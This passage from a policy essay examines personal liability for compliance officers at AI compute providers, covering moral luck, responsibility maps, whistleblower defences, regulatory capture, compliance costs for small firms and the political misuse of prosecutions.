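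Philosophers call this moral luck. In Thomas Nagel's example, one careless lorry driver runs over a child, while another, equally careless, meets nobody on the road. Most people blame the first driver more, though only chance separated the two. If people deserve blame only for what they control, the two compliance officers deserve the same penalty.

A regulator could come close to that without weakening the threat. Take 1,000 careless approvals, of which 20 conceal a dangerous customer.

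1. Under a rule that punishes only harm, the authorities find all 20 and each officer loses $500,000. The total is $10 million, or an average of $10,000 for each careless approval.
2. Under a rule that punishes the careless check, inspectors find one in ten, and 100 officers lose $100,000 each. The total and the average are the same.

The inspection rule applies even when there has been no catastrophe, and it is less likely to ruin anyone. It would probably also deter carelessness better, because officers would regularly see colleagues penalised instead of hearing about one disaster every few years. However, it would require paying for inspectors and expose more people to penalties, so the regulator would need a clear standard for what counts as careless.

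Outcomes would still matter in practice, since a disaster prompts the investigation and makes every warning in the file look more obvious than it was. A regulator could correct for this by giving an independent panel the reseller's file mixed in with nine others, without revealing which customer turned out to be dangerous. The panel should see only what had reached the officer by the day of the signature, including whatever the software had shown. If most of the panel would have approved the reseller, the officer did not ignore a clear warning.

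### Maps of responsibility

Britain's rules for senior bankers offer one way to keep blame from falling by default on whoever signed off. A bank must give each senior manager written responsibilities and keep a map of how these fit together. A compute provider's map could name the people who set commissions, choose the software's alert settings, decide how many compliance staff to hire and can overrule a refusal. After a failure, the regulator would start with whoever held the relevant duty, and nobody on the map could claim that it was another department's job.

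But the provider writes the map and can assign a duty to someone who lacks the power to carry it out. An entry should therefore count only if the person named in it can stop an order, spend the necessary money and speak to the board without a superior's permission. If the compliance officer fails any of these tests, responsibility would pass to the first manager above the officer who meets them all.

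Liability could also rise with authority. A junior employee would be liable only for knowing about the hidden user or deliberately avoiding the truth, a compliance officer also for recklessness, and a senior manager also for failing to take reasonable steps. This would match each person's liability to what they could have changed. It would also remove much of the incentive to keep bad news from senior managers, because they would have to show that they had arranged to receive it.

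Opponents could reply that carelessness is a vague charge against a senior executive who may have made thousands of decisions in the same year. Garrett thought it would be a mistake to create new crimes for complex corporate wrongdoing, including financial negligence, and preferred longer time limits for prosecutors and stricter conditions for settlements. Punishing careless executives with fines and management bans, and imprisoning only people who acted knowingly, would avoid part of that criticism.

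### Officers who spoke up

A compliance officer who asked for help and did not get it should have a defence. The officer would need to have made a written request, before the failure, to someone who could act on it. The request would have to describe the danger with facts, such as the 4,000 hours of checks and the 1,800 hours available to do them. LaFontaine of U.S. Bank would probably not have qualified, because he did not raise the alert caps with the chief executive.

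If a written request always protected officers from liability, they would send one about everything, just as banks that fear penalties report innocent customers. A general request for more staff should therefore not excuse an officer who signs an order despite specific reasons to distrust it. The officer should refuse to sign and pass the decision to an executive, who would take over the liability by approving the order. Anyone who receives a written request can no longer claim ignorance. To stop executives from avoiding these requests, the law could treat one as received once it reaches the address named on the responsibility map.

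The defence does little for an officer who is dismissed for using it. Legal protection against dismissal helps, but an employer can usually find another reason to let them go. A regulator could learn more about these cases by requiring providers to notify it whenever a compliance officer leaves, and by interviewing the officer privately.

Existing American policy also gives the company a long time to prepare its own account. If an employee reports a crime both inside the company and to the Justice Department, the company can still earn the most lenient treatment by reporting it within 120 days. Since March 2026 it must also do so as soon as reasonably practicable. The reseller's training run would last 90 days, so a provider that justified the full delay could report the run a month after the model was finished. For a run still in progress, a deadline of a few days would make more sense.

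### Less credit for junior names

Garrett wants prosecutors to defer charges against a company only if it helps identify the guilty employees. This would address the settlements in which nobody is charged, but it would also give the company more reason to name people, so the content of the evidence matters more than the number of names. For the reseller order, a provider should get credit for naming the account manager only if it also hands over the sales targets, the staffing requests and every message about the customer that went to senior managers.

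The 2026 policy helps a little because prosecutors must now explain in each agreement why the company received the credit it did. Readers could then notice if a provider received a large discount after identifying only a 28-year-old salesperson. But the department's guidance gives nobody enforceable rights, so an employee whom the company wrongly blamed cannot use it to challenge the agreement.

Employees could have a right to respond before an agreement identifies them as guilty, and agreements could leave out their names until a court convicts them. The department could also hold back part of the discount on the provider's fine until the individual cases end. If a trial revealed that the provider had concealed an executive's role in the decision, the provider would lose that money. It would no longer profit from blaming the wrong person, although it would not know its final fine for several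 years.

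## Who gains from writing and enforcing the rules

Compute providers will try to influence the wording of the rules under which their compliance officers could be prosecuted. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that results in policy harmful to the public interest. A harmful rule that nobody lobbied for would not count, nor would a good rule that Amazon requested.

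Regulatory capture could occur in the compute industry in three ways. Large providers could shape the rules to suit themselves, compliance costs could drive out small rivals, and officials could be lenient with companies they hope to work for.

### Microsoft asked for less

Economist George Stigler's 1971 theory predicts that established firms will welcome regulation that keeps competitors out. Microsoft president Brad Smith's call for customer checks seems to fit, since Microsoft could afford them more easily than its smaller rivals. But when the Commerce Department proposed checks on foreign customers in 2024, Microsoft asked it to drop "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" (Friedman 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*).

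Friedman reported in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* that the department received nearly 500 comments, including security objections from Amazon Web Services. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the proposal's term for rented computing.) The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order behind the proposal. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) focused mainly on threats to consumers and free speech. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), most of whose members are small or medium-sized, asked Commerce to withdraw the proposal. BSA, which represents software companies, was more sympathetic and thought customer checks could play an important role if they concentrated on the most capable models, a position close to Egan and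 Heim's.

Large and small firms both wanted less regulation, which is poor evidence that the large firms were trying to exclude the small ones. Allison and Triolo report that industry resistance had already stalled an earlier attempt to write the rules. If companies captured the regulatory process, they did so by keeping a rule from taking effect.

Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One of the three thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs billions of dollars. That reasoning fits AI developers better than compute providers, because a firm can start renting out a few hundred chips for far less. Ball also doubts that large technology firms usually seek new rules to shut out rivals,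 and thinks they have more often exploited existing ones.

Opposing a rule that would not have worked is not regulatory capture. The Coalition and the Chamber both relied on a 2023 report by a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications, which concluded that identity checks on foreign customers would probably not reduce abuse. The committee consists of industry executives, and it acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on rigorous studies of the alternatives. The Commerce Department had little evidence to counter the report, since it admitted that it lacked the data to estimate the value of the proposal's benefits. Because the companies supplied most of the available expertise, they could gain an advantage without misleading anyone.

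Public comments may be a minor part of that advantage. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did. But companies can also make their case in private. In 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, experts considered direct advocacy an important channel, giving examples such as private meetings and dinners with officials.

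Most of those interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

### A check for $39 or $4,500

The Commerce Department (2024) estimated that checking a customer would take 20 minutes. The Coalition put the department's figure at $39 per check and contrasted it with a survey of global banks, which spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews and so had a reason to stress their cost. Twenty minutes may be enough to check a student who rents one chip, but not to find out who owns a reseller.

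Small providers would probably find it harder than large ones to pay for setting up the checks. One Coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. Spread over five years, $1 million is 2% of annual revenue for a provider that takes in $10 million a year. A cloud company with annual revenue of $100 billion could spend a hundred times as much over the same period, and it would be only 0.02% of its revenue.

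The department estimated a total annual cost of $270,672 to $171.7 million across 25 to 1,837 firms, an average of about $10,800 per firm at the low end and $93,500 at the high end. The figure of 1,837 includes every American telecommunications reseller, 99% of which have fewer than 500 employees, but the department did not know how many of them resold cloud services. The Coalition thought a census category with more than 17,000 firms was a better match. The government therefore proposed criminal penalties without knowing even roughly how many small businesses would be subject to them.

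Evidence from banking suggests that the imbalance is real. In 2016 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported that compliance took up 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, but 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. In 2020 GAO compared the cost of anti-money-laundering rules at 11 banks and found that it was generally a heavier burden for the smaller ones. Neither study shows that these costs forced small banks to close, and the number of American banks had been falling for decades. Large banks don't seem to treat the rules as a useful barrier, since their lobby group campaigns to reduce them.

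A compute provider's burden depends mainly on how many small accounts it must check. A $4,500 review of the reseller would cost about 0.06% of the $8 million profit on that order, but the same review would wipe out the profit on a $20,000 order from a university.

### The exclusion for American companies

The November 2026 export rule requires a licence for chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but excludes reported shipments to companies with a US headquarters or parent. This most clearly benefits Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller American firms with data centres in those countries, since their competitors from Singapore, Japan or France have to wait for a licence. A provider that could have rented out 10,000 chips from the first day at $2 per chip-hour loses $28.8 million in revenue if the licence takes 60 days. The exclusion also affects who risks prison, because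 knowingly sending chips to a Singaporean provider without the licence is a crime, while the same shipment to an American competitor in Singapore needs only a report.

The licences are meant to stop diversion. The security argument for exempting American companies is presumably that US authorities can subpoena or prosecute a parent company at home, and that the reports record where the chips went. This is reasonable, but the location of a company's headquarters is only a rough guide to its honesty. Supermicro is based in California, and prosecutors accuse its co-founder of helping to divert servers to China.

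The exclusion gives American providers a commercial advantage without exempting them from the rule's main security measure, the limit on serving Chinese companies from data centres abroad.

This is not enough to prove capture. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule can match a group's wishes even if the group did not cause it. The Bureau of Industry and Security took no public comments on a draft, so there are no comments to show who asked for the exclusion. Allison and Triolo reported in 2024 that French AI experts feared American plans for customer checks would "reinforce American dominance". Foreign governments that share this view may be less willing to adopt matching rules, and compute checks depend on many countries adopting them.

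### From regulator to provider

An official who hopes to work for a provider has a reason to treat it gently, and a provider that hires a former official gains contacts and inside knowledge. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left for a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Two other interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who became a co-founder of the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an EU AI Act exemption that would have helped the company.

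These cases show access but don't show that it changed a decision. Studies of other agencies have mixed results. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher, perhaps because a strong enforcement record made them more attractive to employers.

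A new compute regulator would be especially exposed to industry influence, because few people outside the providers know how a large cluster works. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected more people to move between government and industry once AI rules were in force, and one thought this might reach the scale seen in the defence industry.

### What a prison term changes

Personal liability could increase large providers' advantage over small ones. If each compliance officer demands an extra $100,000 a year to accept the risk of prosecution, a provider with one officer and $10 million in revenue would pay 1% of its revenue, while a provider with 200 officers and $100 billion in revenue would pay 0.02%. The larger provider can also offer better insurance and employ experienced lawyers.

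Prosecutors might also find small firms easier to pursue. The chief executive of a provider with 40 employees may have been on the call when the reseller avoided the question about its customers. If that happened at a company with thousands of salespeople, executives would probably never hear about it.

Large firms could influence how courts judge their rivals' staff. A court deciding whether an officer took reasonable care will ask what other providers do. The 2024 proposal would have let a provider replace the standard identity checks with its own approved programme for deterring abuse. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the government would have looked favourably on members of an industry consortium that shared its tools with smaller providers. IST, a security think tank, consulted companies about how to build such a consortium. It could save small firms a lot of money,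 but its largest members would probably do most to design the tools. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that big technology companies often promote their own internal practices as the standard, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to meet it. Under personal liability, an officer at a small provider could be judged careless for lacking software that only a hyperscaler can afford.

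Supporters of personal liability can answer that the risk of prison would make strict rules less attractive to the executives who lobby for them. Suppose a strict rule drives out small rivals and earns a large provider an extra $50 million a year, while fines for its own failures average $2 million. Shareholders would want the rule. An executive whose bonus rises by $100,000 but who faces a 2% chance of prison would oppose it if they valued avoiding prison at more than $5 million.

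A company would do better to keep the expensive duties, which burden its rivals, and lobby only against the prison term than to oppose the whole rule. Britain and New York both dropped the harshest provisions for individuals from their banking rules before the rules took effect. Legislators should therefore expect companies to concentrate on the fault standard, where changing "should have known" to "knew" could protect a whole management team.

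Which effect is stronger depends on the same standard. If the law punishes carelessness, every provider has to pay for evidence that it took care, which hurts small firms most. An honest provider of any size can avoid the penalty at no extra cost if the law punishes only people who knowingly help a customer hide. A recklessness standard falls between the two, and a list of the warnings that staff must not ignore would keep compliance affordable.

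### Pressure through the staff

A government could also use the penalties to punish a company it dislikes. The Pentagon designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

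The courts disagreed about the government's measures, but Anthropic had the money to challenge them. A compliance officer facing prison might accept any deal, and the employer might give in to protect the officer. In September 2021, for example, Google and Apple removed a voting app made by allies of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from their Russian app stores. The New York Times reported that the authorities had threatened to prosecute named Google employees in Russia. Google gave in without a trial, so no judge ruled on the threat.

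American law gives employees some protection against selective prosecution, but it is hard to use. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant must show that the authorities did not prosecute similar people and that they acted for a forbidden reason. The first compute officer to face charges would have no similar cases to cite.

A broad offence is easier to abuse. If a provider approves 2,000 customers a year and staff miss a required step in 3% of the files, employees will have signed 60 deficient files. An official who wanted to pressure the company could choose any of them. If only reckless approvals are punishable, the official may have no case to bring.

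Favouritism can also protect people from punishment, as the pardon for Binance's founder suggests. A company on good terms with the government may expect that its staff will not be charged, which gives it an advantage that rivals cannot gain by improving their checks.

### Testing the remedies

A threshold based on the size of the order could protect small providers without creating a loophole for attackers. The Commerce Department refused to exempt small firms because attackers could simply use them, and it was right about that. An order-size threshold would spare a small provider from checking hundreds of minor accounts but still cover the reseller's 10,000 chips. The threshold will also attract lobbying. Morrison Foerster has already advised companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000-unit limit in the November rule and on how the rule adds up chips at different sites. Whenever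 the regulator changes the threshold, it should publish its reasons and a list of the companies that met officials about it.

Some fixed costs would remain. The 2024 proposal would have let resellers adopt their supplier's checking programme. That saves money but may require them to share customer lists with a supplier that also competes with them. A jointly funded checking service with small providers on its board would avoid this problem.

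Published enforcement criteria would help employees prove unequal treatment. The regulator could state which failures lead to personal charges and report each year how many cases it opened, dropped and pursued, by size of provider. If staff at small providers made up 90% of those charged but handled 10% of the large orders, legislators would have reason to ask why. The criteria would help less where officials can cite national security, because they may then refuse to explain a decision. The criteria must also leave out monitoring details that would help a hidden user avoid detection.

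Independent prosecutors are the best protection against political threats, but they are hard to guarantee in the United States, where the president can dismiss the attorney general and the senior federal prosecutors. It would be easier to adopt a narrower rule that bars an agency from referring a provider's employees for prosecution while it is in a contract dispute with the provider. The Pentagon, for example, was both Anthropic's customer and its accuser. The rule would need an exception for urgent threats, with a judge's approval, because otherwise a company could protect its staff by starting a dispute.

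Limits on moving between the regulator and industry can be fairly short. Federal law already permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on specific matters they handled personally, and it bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave. A compute regulator could extend the one-year limit to every inspector and keep staff recruited from a provider off cases against its competitors for their first two years. A complete ban on moving to industry would deter many of the engineers the regulator needs, leaving it even more dependent on what the providers choose to tell it.
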